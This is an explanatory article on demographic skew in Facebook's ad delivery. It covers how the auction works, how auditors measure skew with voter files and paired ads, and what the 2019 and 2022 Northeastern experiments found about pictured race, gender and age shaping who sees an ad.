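# Demographic skew in online ad delivery: how ads reach people who resemble those pictured

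## How an online ad finds its viewers and how researchers measure skew

Demographic skew in online ad delivery is a difference in the make-up of the audiences that see two ads run under the same conditions. For example, in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) ran two Facebook ads for the same job at the same time, with the same budget and targeting the same racially balanced list of people. Only the face in the picture differed. Facebook delivered one ad to an audience that was 56% white and the other to one that was 29% white.

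Across the Northeastern University study, pictures of Black people went more often to Black users than pictures of white people did. This is an example of *congruent skew*, which is skew towards users who share the pictured person's *implied identity* (the race, gender or age that the picture suggests). The evidence for congruent skew is strong for race, weaker for age and mixed for gender, and nearly all of it comes from Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram.

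The 27-point gap in the opening pair is wider than the average for the study's job ads, which was about 10 points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. Each combination of job and face in that campaign averaged roughly 500 impressions (an impression is one showing of an ad). With that many impressions, sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points between two ads.

### Targeting and delivery

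The advertiser and the platform both influence who sees an ad. The advertiser controls *targeting*, the choice of which users are eligible to see it. On Facebook, an advertiser can select users by age, location, interests and behaviour, or upload a list of named people with their addresses, phone numbers or emails, which Facebook matches to accounts. Meta calls such a list a Custom Audience. All the users the advertiser makes eligible form the *target audience*.

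In *ad delivery*, the platform chooses which eligible users get the ad. These users, the *actual audience*, are usually a small fraction of the people the advertiser asked for. In one of the Northeastern campaigns, the uploaded lists held about 1.4 million names each, but all 200 ads together reached only about 24,000 people. An advertiser can upload a demographically balanced list but can't control which few per cent of it the platform picks.

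Public debate about discrimination in online ads began with targeting, because advertisers could once exclude people by traits close to race. Facebook has since removed age, gender and similar targeting options for housing, job and credit ads. Kaplan and colleagues point out that this leaves more of the decision about who sees an ad to the delivery system, and also removes tools a well-meaning advertiser might use to correct a skewed audience.

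The advertiser also tells the delivery system what result it wants: clicks, purchases, app installations, or as many views as possible. This choice has a large effect on who sees the ad. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, a developer guide updated in June 2026, Facebook uses this goal to decide who gets the ad, so an advertiser who wants installations reaches people who are more likely to install the app. The Northeastern team chose the objective "Traffic", which asks for clicks.

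### The auction

Whenever a user scrolls to a place where an ad could appear, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose target audience includes that user. The highest bid does not necessarily win. Facebook scores each ad by its *total value*:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The *estimated action rate* is the platform's machine-learning prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants. The ad quality measure is lower for scams, clickbait and poor images. Most advertisers set a budget rather than a bid for each person, and the platform bids on their behalf and spreads the spending over the life of the ad. Instagram lists the same three factors in a help page on how its ads use machine learning, and tells users that they get the ad with the highest total value.

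Meta's descriptions of the terms have changed slightly. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) interpreted Facebook's documentation to mean that the estimated action rate described how users in general responded to an ad, while the third term, then called "ad quality and relevance", contained the forecast for the individual user. Meta's later description puts the individual forecast in the estimated action rate. Under both descriptions, the score includes a prediction of how the individual user will respond to the ad.

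A small difference in predicted click rates can determine who sees an ad. Suppose a hospital advertises a nursing job and bids $2.00 per click. The model predicts a 1.5% chance of a click for one user, Ruth, and 1.2% for another, Carol, a difference of three clicks in a thousand. If ad quality adds half a cent, the job ad's total value is 2.00 × 0.015 + 0.005 = $0.035 for Ruth and 2.00 × 0.012 + 0.005 = $0.029 for Carol. A shoe shop competes for both women with a bid of $1.00, a predicted click rate of 2.7% and the same ad quality, so its ad has a total value of $0.032. Ruth therefore sees the job ad, and Carol sees the shoe ad.

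Over many users the effect is less stark, but it can still exceed the difference in the forecasts. Suppose 1,000 users have Ruth's forecast and 1,000 have Carol's, and the value of the best rival ad is spread evenly between 2 and 4 cents. The job ad beats its rivals for 750 users of Ruth's kind and 450 of Carol's, so forecasts in a ratio of 5 to 4 produce an audience in a ratio of 5 to 3. The hospital did not ask for this skew, and the formula contains no term for race, gender or age. But if forecasts differ on average between demographic groups, the ad will reach those groups at different rates, and a new photograph that changes the forecasts will also change the audience.

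Real auctions are more complicated than this. Ali and colleagues note that platforms sometimes skip an advertiser who has just won an auction for the same user, and that they limit the rate of spending so that a budget lasts. The platforms document little of this, and outsiders cannot see the forecasts for individual users. Researchers therefore buy ads and count who received them.

### Measuring race by place

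Researchers can easily get part of the count from Facebook, which gives every advertiser a running report of an ad's impressions and *reach*, the number of different people who saw it. Facebook will break these figures down by age, gender and location, but not by race, and it does not name the people.

Ali and colleagues got around this by using location as a proxy for race. Some US states publish voter files that include each voter's name, address and self-reported race. A researcher can select only white voters from one location and only Black voters from another, then upload both groups together as a Custom Audience. Ads delivered in the first location must have gone to white voters, and ads delivered in the second to Black voters, apart from a few people who were travelling. The overall racial make-up of each location doesn't matter, because the researcher selects the individual voters.

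The obvious weakness is that places differ in other ways. People in one state may use Facebook more, or cost less to reach. So the researcher runs a second copy of the ad with the places reversed and adds the two together. The 2022 study used Florida and North Carolina. Here is the count with invented numbers, for one ad:

| | Seen in Florida | Seen in North Carolina | Seen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
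| Copy 1: white voters from Florida, Black voters from North Carolina | 40 (white) | 30 (Black) | 1 (ignored) |
| Copy 2: Black voters from Florida, white voters from North Carolina | 60 (Black) | 20 (white) | 1 (ignored) |

This example assumes that Facebook delivers twice as readily in Florida as in North Carolina, whatever the voter's race, and that it reaches three Black voters for every two white ones within each state. Taken separately, copies 1 and 2 give misleading figures of 43% and 75% Black. Adding them gives 90 Black and 60 white viewers, or 60% Black. This matches the assumed three-to-two ratio because Florida's extra traffic raises the count for each race in one of the two copies, so it cancels out.

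People who travel or move still cause errors. Ali and colleagues divided North Carolina by media market, the groups of counties that share broadcast stations, and about 10% of their deliveries fell outside the markets they had chosen. Kaplan and colleagues used whole states that do not share a border, which reduced that share to below 1%. A white Floridian on holiday in North Carolina would be counted as Black in copy 1, but the same trip by a voter in copy 2 would produce the opposite error, so these errors add noise without biasing the result in one direction.

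The lists also need to be balanced by other traits, such as age. If the Black voters on a list were younger than the white ones, a preference for younger users would look like a preference for Black users. The Northeastern team therefore drew equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men within each of six age bands.

The method measures something narrower than "race" in the everyday sense. It covers only registered voters, and the studies so far have sorted them into Black and white only, so they would have missed a skew that affected Hispanic or Asian users. Ali and colleagues found that 93% of the voters in their North Carolina file reported being one of those two races.

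### Why an even split is not the benchmark

When an ad targets a list that is half Black and half white, a 50/50 audience is not a neutral baseline for measuring skew. The audience can depart from 50/50 for reasons that have nothing to do with the ad's content.

Facebook cannot reach everyone on a list of voters that a researcher uploads. Some have no account or have one under other details, and the share missing may differ by group. Facebook did not tell Ali and colleagues how many of their voters it had matched, so they could not work out the true mix of eligible users. Activity also matters, since a person who opens the app ten times a day gives the platform far more chances to show an ad than one who opens it once a week. Where other advertisers compete harder for one group, ads to that group cost more, so a modest budget reaches fewer of its members.

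These effects are large. In the 2022 campaign with portraits, people aged 45 and over made up 58% of the target audience but received more than 70% of the ads. Pictures of white people reached audiences that were 56% Black on average, while pictures of Black people, run alongside them, reached audiences that were 74% Black. The finding came from comparing the two sets of ads, since an observer who saw only the first set might have concluded that white faces draw Black viewers.

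Researchers therefore use *paired ads*, two ads that run at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, but differ in one feature. Habits, prices and matching rates affect both ads equally, so a difference between the two audiences points to how the delivery system treated the feature that varied. The ads run at the same time because different people are online in the morning and at night. They have the same budget because budget alone can change who sees an ad. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with different daily spending limits, the audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest.

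Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, call this the only known way for an outsider to separate the delivery algorithm's part from such market effects. An earlier test that Ali and colleagues discuss shows why the method is needed. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran ads about careers in science and engineering, and more men than women saw them. The delivery system might have predicted less interest among women, or women might have cost more to reach. Results from a single ad could not distinguish between these explanations.

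To measure the skew between two ads, researchers compare one group's share of each audience. If s₁ is the share of, say, Black users in the first ad's audience and s₂ is their share in the second's, the skew is D = s₂ − s₁. Suppose the first ad is the one in the table above, with a 60% Black audience, and the second is identical except for the face and reaches 75 Black and 75 white viewers. The shares differ by 10 points. To test whether chance could explain the difference, researchers divide D by its standard error to get a z-score, here about 1.7 in magnitude. That is just above the threshold of 1.64 that Imana and colleagues set, but well below the 2.58 that Ali and colleagues required. With 150 viewers per ad, even a 10-point gap may be due to chance, so the stronger studies pool dozens of pictures.

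Comparing paired ads shows how their delivery differs, but not whether either ad was skewed on its own. In the opening pair, we can't tell from the two percentages whether Facebook steered the first ad towards white users, the second towards Black users, or both. Researchers also can't safely compare gaps measured in different months, since prices and habits will have shifted in between. Kaplan and colleagues ran stock photographs and computer-generated faces on different days, so they declined to compare the exact sizes of the two effects.

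### When researchers have to guess race

Only a few US states publish voter files that record race, so the method is limited to people who live in those states. To study anyone else, auditors have to estimate race, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and place of residence to calculate a probability for each racial group. Lenders, health researchers and tax auditors also use BISG.

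BISG makes many mistakes. Imana and colleagues ran it on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew, and accepted a guess whenever its probability passed 50%. Of the people it labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% were neither Black nor white. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black and 3% were neither.

Errors like these conceal skew more often than they exaggerate it, although the researchers say they began by assuming that both were equally likely. They explain why with a worked example. An auditor targets 30,000 people with two ads, and each ad reaches 6.5% of them. The second ad is neutral. For the first, the delivery system cuts a Black person's chance of seeing it by 13%, to about 5.7%, and raises everyone else's by 13%, to about 7.3%.

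If the auditor knows each person's race and targets two ads at 15,000 Black and 15,000 white people, the first ad reaches 848 Black and 1,102 white viewers and the second reaches 975 of each. Black viewers make up 43% of the first ad's audience and 50% of the second's, a skew of 7 points. The z-score is 4.07, so the difference is far larger than chance would be likely to produce.

If the auditor has to guess each person's race, the audit can miss the skew even though the system treats each person exactly as before. Only 7,466 of the 15,000 people labelled Black are Black. The first ad reaches 422 of them, along with 521 white people and 33 others who were also labelled Black, and the auditor counts all 976 as Black. The ad also reaches 1,065 of the 15,000 people labelled white. The apparent Black share of its audience is therefore 48%, against 50% for the neutral ad. The measured skew falls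 from 7 points to 2 and the z-score drops to 1.39, so the auditor reports no significant difference. This happens because each label includes both people the system favours and people it disfavours, and the two effects partly cancel out.

Imana and colleagues prove that, in their model, guessing people's race always makes a real skew look smaller and never creates a skew where none exists. Larger tests reduce the problem. In their simulations with 10,000 targeted people, audits using true race detected cuts of 8% to 26% in Black people's chances of seeing the ad, while audits using guessed race missed them. With 150,000 people, the cuts that only the true-race audits detected were about 1% to 6%. A stricter rule for accepting guesses also helps, but it excludes everyone whose name and address are weak evidence of race, which makes it harder to assemble a large enough list.

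They also offer a correction for auditors who know the typical error rates of the guesses. The auditor uses the two counts that the platform reports to solve for two unknowns (the overall delivery rate and the strength of the skew), then recomputes the audience. In the simulations, this recovered skews that errors in the raw guesses had masked. However, the simulated deliveries followed the same model that the correction assumes, and the researchers have not tested the correction on live ads or accounted for uncertainty in the error rates.

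The model mainly assumes that delivery responds to people's true race, or to behaviour that tracks it closely, and that errors in guessing race are unrelated to the skew. This is reasonable for a platform with rich data on each user. The assumption would fail if the system responded to neighbourhood itself, because BISG also uses neighbourhood to guess race, and guessed race might then track the skew more closely than true race does. Otherwise, skew measured with guessed race probably understates the true skew, and finding no skew with a small list is weak evidence that delivery was even.

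## The 2019 experiment with nearly transparent pictures

In late March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sued Facebook over discrimination in housing ads. Facebook answered that HUD had "no evidence" that ad delivery contributed to discrimination. On 3 April, Ali and colleagues released the first version of a study measuring how Facebook's system delivered ads. They had spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, and they found that changing the picture could turn a mostly male audience into a mostly female one. A picture could affect delivery even when it was too faint for viewers to make out.

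Most of these tests concerned gender, which Facebook reports to advertisers, so the researchers did not need voter files. They generated 20 lists of a million random North American phone numbers, and Facebook matched each list to about 220,000 users. Using separate lists kept their ads from bidding against one another. The researchers repeated some tests on all adult users in the United States to check that the results did not depend on the lists.

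### Budget and price

Price can skew an ad's audience even when the ad stays the same. Lambrecht and Tucker's ads for science careers had reached more men than women, even though women clicked on them more often. They suggested that this made women more expensive to reach, so an advertiser would lose more auctions for women than for men.

Ali and colleagues tested the idea by running several copies of one ad at each of six daily budgets: $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. Men's share of the audience fell as the budget rose, with a correlation of −0.88 when the ad targeted all US users and −0.73 when it targeted the phone-number lists.

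This fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation. It also means that a platform could stop predicting which users will like an ad and still deliver it unevenly, because some users cost more to reach than others. In the later tests, every ad in a comparison had the same budget, usually $20 a day.

### Which part of the ad drives the skew

The researchers then made one ad about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics, expecting the first to appeal mainly to men and the second mainly to women. They did not target either ad by gender. Facebook delivered the bodybuilding ad to an audience that was more than 75% male on average, and the cosmetics ad to one that was more than 90% female.

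To find out which part of the ads caused this, they stripped both down to a web link, with a blank picture and no headline or text. The audience was still slightly more male for the ad that linked to bodybuilding.com (48% men) than for the one that linked to elle.com (40%). Restoring the text or the headline made no appreciable difference to either audience. When they restored the picture, the bodybuilding ad's audience became 91% men and the cosmetics ad's became 5%. Adding the words back as well had no significant effect.

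The text of an ad also affected who saw it. When the researchers swapped the pictures on the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads, both mismatched ads had less skewed audiences than the originals. The ad with the bodybuilding picture and cosmetics text came closest to an even split between men and women. The paper's introduction states that the cosmetics picture with bodybuilding text reached women at the same rate as the full cosmetics ad, but its results section reports a weaker skew for mismatched ads. It is safer to conclude that the picture had the largest effect and the rest of the ad had some effect.

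In the test with swapped pictures, the audiences differed from the start of the run, before many people had had a chance to react. If the delivery system had begun by showing the ads evenly and shifted them towards men only after seeing that men clicked more, the skew would have taken time to appear.

In another test, the researchers let the two original ads run for 6 hours and 32 minutes and then swapped their pictures. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed. Click rates among men and women showed no significant change that could account for this. Clicks are much rarer than views, though, so the comparison could have missed a modest change in how people responded. The researchers needed a test in which viewers had no reason to respond differently to the two pictures.

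### Pictures that only software could read

Many image formats store a transparency value for each pixel alongside its colour. A photograph set to 98% transparent looks like a white square on a white background, although the file still contains the original colours. On the usual brightness scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), its black pixels appear at about 250, so the whole picture falls between 250 and 255.

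Ali and colleagues chose five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women. The pictures included a military scene, a mixed martial arts fight and a rose, according to an April 2019 report in The Intercept. The researchers made a 98% transparent copy of each. They could not use 100% because Facebook's upload check treated all fully transparent pictures as the same file and refused the duplicates.

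The researchers also had to change the advertising objective. With "Traffic", which is meant to get clicks, Facebook automatically raised the contrast, and the faint pictures became visible. With "Reach", which is meant to show the ad to as many people as possible, the pictures stayed white. The researchers confirmed this by targeting themselves with the ads and viewing the pictures in the Facebook app and on the website.

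The test compared 25 ads: the ten visible pictures, their ten invisible copies and five plain white images. All ran at the same time with the same headline, text, link and budget. On the phone-number lists, the ads with stereotypically male pictures reached an audience that was about 43% men, compared with 39% for those with stereotypically female pictures. The plain white images fell in between. For both the male and female pictures, the researchers found no significant difference in who received the visible and invisible versions.

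The gap grew when the researchers targeted all US users. The audience was about 60% men for the invisible male pictures and about 45% men for the invisible female ones. The difference had a z-score over 10, far above the study's threshold of 2.58. The researchers had predicted this increase, reasoning that a bigger pool gives the delivery system more users and more auctions in which to find the ones it scores highly.

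These results are hard to explain by viewers' reactions to the ads, because men would have had to respond better to one set of white squares than to another that looked the same and carried the same words. The two sets differed only in the data inside the image files, so Facebook's software must have processed that data, and the result must have affected which users received the ad. Ali and colleagues concluded that Facebook was automatically classifying pictures and using the output to estimate how relevant an ad would be to each user.

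Much of the same team later found similar evidence using web pages instead of pictures. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, made three copies of an ad that showed an American flag and urged people to register to vote. When Facebook reviews an ad, it automatically visits the page the ad links to. The researchers set up their web server to recognise these visits and return a copy of Donald Trump's campaign site for one ad, Bernie Sanders's for another and a neutral voting page for the third. Users who clicked any of the three ads went to the same neutral page.

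Facebook still delivered the ads to politically different audiences and charged different prices to reach them. As with the transparent pictures, viewers saw identical ads, so Facebook's systems must have used the content to choose an audience without waiting for reactions. This experiment makes it less likely that the earlier result came from a quirk in how Facebook handled transparent files, though it doesn't test image classification itself.

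### What the test leaves unknown about the classifier

The test shows that image data affected delivery but little about how. Ali and colleagues did not know whether Facebook's software ignored the transparency values and read the original colours, or used the flattened, nearly white version. A computer can distinguish a brightness of 250 from 255 even if a person can't, so the flattened version may have held enough information to affect delivery.

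The researchers also did not know what the software extracts from a picture. It might label objects, such as a flower or a football. Or it might turn each picture into a set of numbers and look for earlier ads with similar numbers, in which case it could send a picture mostly to men without having any category for "male interest". Meta has published little that would settle this. Instagram tells users on its machine learning help page that the estimated action rate may draw on their activity on and off Meta's services "as well as other factors", but does not explain there how its models use pictures.

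It is also unclear which part of the auction score produced the difference. The advertiser had asked for views rather than clicks, so a forecast of clicks is not an obvious explanation. The skew may instead have come from the relevance measure that Facebook included in the score at the time.

People's behaviour could still be the ultimate source of the skew. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad-serving algorithm discriminates by gender and race* (2019) explains that Facebook's models learn from how people responded to past ads. If men had clicked more on earlier ads with fight scenes, a model could predict that they would like a new one before anyone had seen it. Reactions to the current ad can also affect delivery, as Instagram tells users that its predictions for an ad improve as more people view it. The transparency test rules out such reactions as the cause of this gap, but they may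 still influence delivery in general.

The test also used only ten pictures, which the researchers chose for their stereotypical appeal, and measured only gender. A fight scene that goes mostly to men shows that subject matter affects delivery, but it does not establish congruent skew, in which a picture of a man goes to men because it shows a man.

### Job and housing ads

Ali and colleagues next ran more realistic ads, starting with music, and measured the audience's race as well as gender. An ad for a list of the year's top 30 albums reached an audience that was 45% white. The audience was 80% white for a country albums ad and 13% white for a hip-hop albums ad. The researchers accepted that the system could be working as intended if musical tastes differ between racial groups. They regarded job and housing ads differently because US law prohibits discrimination in such ads.

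The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, each with its own headline, text, picture and link to real listings. The ads ran for 24 hours and targeted the same list of North Carolina voters, split almost evenly between Black and white people. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for janitor ads was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. For supermarket cashier ads the audience was 85% female, and for taxi driver ads it was 75% Black.

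Comparing 11 jobs gives 55 pairs, and some would probably differ by chance. The researchers therefore lowered their significance threshold from 0.01 to 0.01/55, or about 0.0002. Most of the differences between jobs remained significant. Competition from other advertisers can't easily explain them either, since all the job ads competed for the same users at the same time.

The figures for race are less certain than those for gender. The job ads targeted white voters around Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham and Black voters around Charlotte, Greensboro and Greenville, with no second run that swapped the regions. A stronger interest in taxi work around Charlotte could therefore look like a racial difference. Kaplan and colleagues later swapped the regions and still found clear racial differences between jobs, so geography is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

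For housing, Ali and colleagues did run both arrangements, citing this problem. They varied whether a home was for rent or for sale and whether it was cheap or luxurious. White users made up an estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% for cheap houses to buy. An unrelated ad that linked to Google's home page reached an audience similar to the one for luxury rentals. The housing ads showed little skew by gender.

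Press coverage from April 2019 gives a wider range than the published paper. The Intercept quoted the paper's first version, in which some housing ads reached audiences that were over 85% white and others reached audiences that were over 65% Black. That version reported on a different set of ads, some of which pictured a Black or a white family. The published paper replaced them with the ads described above, so its narrower range is the better one to cite.

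In the job and housing tests, the words and link changed along with the picture, so the results cannot be used to tell how much of the skew came from the pictures. The researchers also warned that they had measured only their own ads. Facebook might deliver another company's lumber ad quite differently, although the size of the skew in a small sample suggests that real employers' ads are affected too.

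### Facebook's response

In its press statement, Facebook did not dispute the findings or mention image classification. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company opposed discrimination in any form and had made important changes to its targeting tools, which were "only a first step". The spokesperson said the company had also been examining its delivery system with academics and civil rights experts and was exploring further changes. Separately, Facebook asked the researchers to label their racial figures as estimates, and they did.

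That October, Alan Mislove, one of the study's researchers, told members of Congress about the findings before Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the House Financial Services Committee. Its chair, Maxine Waters, raised discriminatory ad delivery in her opening statement. In Northeastern University's *Advertisers might not know it, but Facebook’s ad delivery service still discriminates* (2019), Mislove said he did not think Facebook was actively trying to discriminate. He thought a system built to optimise engagement would produce such results anyway, and added that outsiders did not know how the company calculated relevance.

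In response to the HUD lawsuit, Meta later agreed to build a system that brings an ad's audience closer to the make-up of the users eligible to see it. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes this system as an exception among platform controls, which otherwise do not counter the risk that predicted relevance will skew an ad's audience.

### Whether the person in the picture mattered

The researchers also used the job ads in a first attempt to measure the effect of the person pictured. For each job, they ran five versions of the ad, with stock photographs of a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman and a scene with nobody in it, and published the audience for each. Kaplan and colleagues, whose team included two of the same researchers, later called the results inconclusive on whether the person's race or gender affected delivery.

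The design was unlikely to give a clear answer because each job had only one photograph for each combination of race and gender, and stock photographs also differ in pose, clothing, lighting and background. If the ad with the Black nurse reached more Black users than the ad with the white nurse, any of those details might have been responsible. Separating the effect of the person from the effect of the photograph would require many pictures of each group, or pictures that differed only in the person's apparent race, gender or age.

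## The 2022 experiment with portraits that differ in race, gender and age

In March and April 2022, Kaplan and colleagues ran three campaigns of 200 Facebook ads each. Within a campaign, the ads differed only in the face pictured. Two campaigns used stock photographs of many different people, and one used computer-generated faces in which the researchers could change one trait at a time. In all three campaigns, a face's apparent race had a large effect on who saw the ad. Age had a smaller effect, and the effect of gender depended on which users were eligible to see the ads and on how old the pictured person looked.

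The paper puts the project's total ad spending at over $2,800. Two press reports, Gizmodo's *Facebook Segments Ads by Race and Age Based on Photos* and Northeastern University's *Facebook’s ad delivery algorithm is discriminating based on race, gender and age*, put it at tens of thousands of dollars. The paper's figure is better supported because the paper also lists the cost of each main campaign. The three campaigns with portraits cost $1,461 in total.

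### A hundred stock photographs

The researchers bought licences for 100 photographs from Shutterstock, a commercial picture library. The photographs showed five different people for each of the 20 combinations of age (child, teenager, adult, middle-aged or elderly), gender (male or female) and race (Black or white). The researchers labelled the pictures themselves, checked their labels against the picture owners' descriptions where these existed, and cropped each picture to a square around the face.

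The experiment averaged results over 50 Black and 50 white faces, so details such as clothing and background had much less influence than in the 2019 job ads, which used one photograph per combination.

The ads promoted Northeastern's online guide to careers in project management, with text adapted from an ad for one of the university's master's programmes. Each picture ran in two copies, one for each arrangement of the Florida and North Carolina voter lists. The all-ages campaign ran for 24 hours on a budget of $2 per ad and produced 36,535 impressions, or about 365 per picture.

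Pictures of Black people reached an audience that was 73.8% Black, compared with 56.3% for pictures of white people. Almost every picture of a white person had a whiter audience than almost every picture of a Black person, so a few odd photographs can't have produced the difference.

Pictures of white people also reached a mostly Black audience. The skew is the difference of 17.5 percentage points between the two sets of ads.

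By the same figures, if the two sets of ads had equal numbers of impressions, about 63% of the portraits shown to white users pictured white people, and about 57% of those shown to Black users pictured Black people.

### How to read the regression

An average for one trait can hide the influence of another. The researchers therefore used linear regression, which estimates how much each trait of the pictured person adds to some share of the audience when the other traits stay the same. One of their regressions predicts the Black share of a picture's audience in the all-ages campaign:

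| Trait of the person pictured | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Intercept (a white adult man) | 0.570 |
| Black | +0.181 |
| Female | −0.028 |
| Child | +0.028 |
| Teenager | −0.032 |
| Middle-aged | +0.022 |
| Elderly | +0.008 |

The intercept is the prediction when none of the other traits applies, so a picture of a white adult man has a predicted audience that is 57.0% Black. The prediction for any other picture is the intercept plus the coefficients that apply. For a Black adult man, that is 0.570 + 0.181 = 0.751, or 75.1%. For an elderly white woman, it is 0.570 − 0.028 + 0.008 = 0.550, or 55.0%.

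Of the six traits, only race has a statistically significant coefficient. If race had no effect, a coefficient this far from zero would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The other five coefficients could easily be due to chance, so the two-point gap between the white man and the elderly white woman isn't good evidence that gender or age had an effect.

The regression has an R² of 0.62, so the listed traits account for 62% of the variation in the Black share from picture to picture. Part of the remainder must be chance, because a share measured on 365 impressions can easily be off by 5 percentage points. Other details of the photographs may explain some of it too.

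This kind of model assumes that a trait adds the same amount regardless of the person's other traits. That is reasonable for race, since pictures of Black people reached a more heavily Black audience at all five ages, but it fits gender poorly, because the effect of gender changed with the age of the person pictured.

### The same photographs with younger viewers

Older users had received most of the impressions in the all-ages campaign, so its results might have applied mainly to them. To check, Kaplan and colleagues ran the same 100 photographs with the audience capped at age 45. The paper calls this a rerun, although its list of campaigns dates it six days before the all-ages campaign.

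The racial skew persisted when the campaign excluded older users, so they were not responsible for it. With the age cap, a picture of a Black person raised the Black share of the audience by 25 percentage points, compared with 18 in the all-ages campaign. This difference does not establish that Facebook sorts younger users more strongly by race, because the two campaigns ran on different days and the age-capped one had a budget of $3.50 per ad instead of $2, owing to delays in Facebook's ad review.

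### Faces that differ in one trait

Even with 100 Shutterstock photographs, the researchers couldn't be sure that Facebook's system was responding to the race, gender or age of the people pictured. If the Black people tended to wear different clothes from the white people, or to stand against different backgrounds, the system might have responded to those details instead. To rule that out, the researchers needed pictures of the same "person" with a different race, gender or age.

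They made them with StyleGAN 2, an image generator trained on photographs of real people. It starts from a list of 512 random numbers and passes them through 18 layers of 512 values each, which determine the face that appears. Changing these 9,216 internal values changes the face. The generator has no labelled control for age or race, however, so the researchers had to work out which combination of values corresponded to each trait:

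1. They generated 50,000 random faces and saved the internal values behind each one.
2. They ran the faces through Deepface, a face-analysis program, which estimated each face's gender, race and age.
3. For each trait, they fitted a regression that predicted Deepface's estimate from the internal values. This gave every value a weight, which was large if the value was closely tied to the trait and near zero if it was not.
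4. They used the full set of weights as a direction. Moving a face's values along it strengthened the trait, and moving them the other way weakened it.

The last step is a simple addition:

new values = old values + step size × weights

Suppose the generator had only three internal values and the regression for age gave them weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0. A step of size 5 would move a face with the values 1, 2 and 7 to 5, 5 and 7, and the generator would then draw an older-looking face. The third value has a weight of 0, so whatever it controls, such as the background, would stay the same. In the real generator, changing the age can also shift other features a little.

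The researchers chose five starting faces and made 20 versions of each, one for every combination of age, gender and race. The 20 versions had nearly the same clothes, background and head position. The researchers then ran the same ad with these 100 pictures in place of the stock photographs, again with a younger audience.

Synthetic pictures of Black adults reached an audience that was 81% Black, against 50% for white adults. The gap was smaller when the regression averaged over all five ages, at 23 points. The table compares the main effects in the three campaigns, in percentage points:

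| Effect of the picture | Stock photographs, all ages | Stock photographs, younger users | Synthetic faces, younger users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black person, on the Black share of the audience | +18.1 | +25.3 | +23.4 |
| Female person, on the women's share | −2.6 (not significant) | +7.8 | +13.8 |
| Child instead of an adult, on the women's share | +9.2 | +13.3 | +16.4 |

The synthetic faces make it very unlikely that clothing or backgrounds caused the racial skew, but they don't show which part of a face mattered. Moving a face along the "Black" direction can change its skin tone, hair and features together, and Facebook's system might respond to any of them.

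For the same reason, the experiment doesn't establish that Facebook's software gives faces a racial label. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "effectively, it is doing race classification on pictures of people", since it learns that some pictures get more clicks from Black users. The researchers wrote that nobody can read race or gender from a face, especially not the face of someone who doesn't exist, and that the pictures they used only needed to imply these traits to another machine.

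### Age

In the all-ages campaign, pictures of older people tended to reach older users. People aged 45 and over made up 80.5% of the audience for pictures of elderly people and 78.2% for pictures of middle-aged people, compared with 70.5% for pictures of adults in the next age group down. In the regression for users aged 65 and over, an elderly face raised their share of the audience by 11.8 percentage points and a middle-aged face raised it by 5.1 points.

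The pattern is less regular among younger faces. Pictures of teenagers reached an older audience than pictures of adults did, with 75.6% of it aged 45 or over. The adult figure was lower mainly because of pictures of men, whose audience was 64.6% aged 45 or over, compared with 76.5% for pictures of adult women.

The two campaigns that excluded elderly users add only partial support. In both, a child's face lowered the share of viewers aged 35 and over by about 9 percentage points. An elderly face had no significant effect in either, but these campaigns could not test whether elderly faces reach elderly people. The evidence for that comes from a single campaign with 20 photographs of elderly people.

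The idea of resemblance is also hard to apply to pictures of children. The target lists came from voter files, so every viewer was an adult, and a child's picture could reach younger adults but not other children.

### Gender and the pictures of young women

In the all-ages campaign, pictures of women reached an audience that was 50.5% women, and pictures of men reached one that was 53.2% women. The researchers had expected pictures of women to be shown more often to women, but the difference was in the opposite direction and too small to be statistically significant.

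Splitting the pictures by age explains much of this. The audience was 58% women for pictures of older women, but 43% women for pictures of teenage girls. These effects partly cancel out when averaged over all ages. Kaplan and colleagues trace part of the pattern to men over 55, who received far more of the ads with younger women than of those with younger men. They report a weaker effect with the sexes reversed among women over 55, but not for pictures of adult or older men.

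The age cap helps test this explanation. With users over 45 excluded, a picture of a woman raised the women's share of the audience by 7.8 points, and by 13.8 points with the synthetic faces. Both effects are significant. Removing the older men therefore seems to have revealed a modest skew toward the gender pictured. But older men don't fully explain the results, because the researchers report that synthetic pictures of young women still went disproportionately to men under the age cap.

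Some public accounts made these results sound simpler than they were. Alan Mislove, another of the researchers, told Northeastern University that pictures of women "in general" go more to women, with young women as the exception. That fits the two campaigns with younger audiences but not the one that covered all ages. Gizmodo wrote that ads with teenage girls went mostly to men over 55. Men of all ages made up 57% of that audience, so a safer description is that older men saw a disproportionate number of these ads.

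The researchers noticed that changing a synthetic face from male to female also tended to broaden its smile. This was probably because the women among the generated faces smiled more, so the values that control smiling helped to predict the label "female" and became part of the gender direction. The larger effect with synthetic faces may therefore partly reflect how viewers responded to the smile, or how Facebook predicted they would respond.

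More synthetic faces would not solve this problem, because every female version would have the same side effect. Such edits may also change how people respond to an ad. *AdSEE* (2023) describes a system that edits faces in ads by changing a generator's internal values to find versions that attract more clicks. The stock photographs were not edited this way and still showed a gender effect among younger users, so the smile probably isn't the only cause, unless the women in those photographs also smiled more than the men. Testing pictures of men edited to smile as broadly as the women would help separate the effect of gender from that of smiling.

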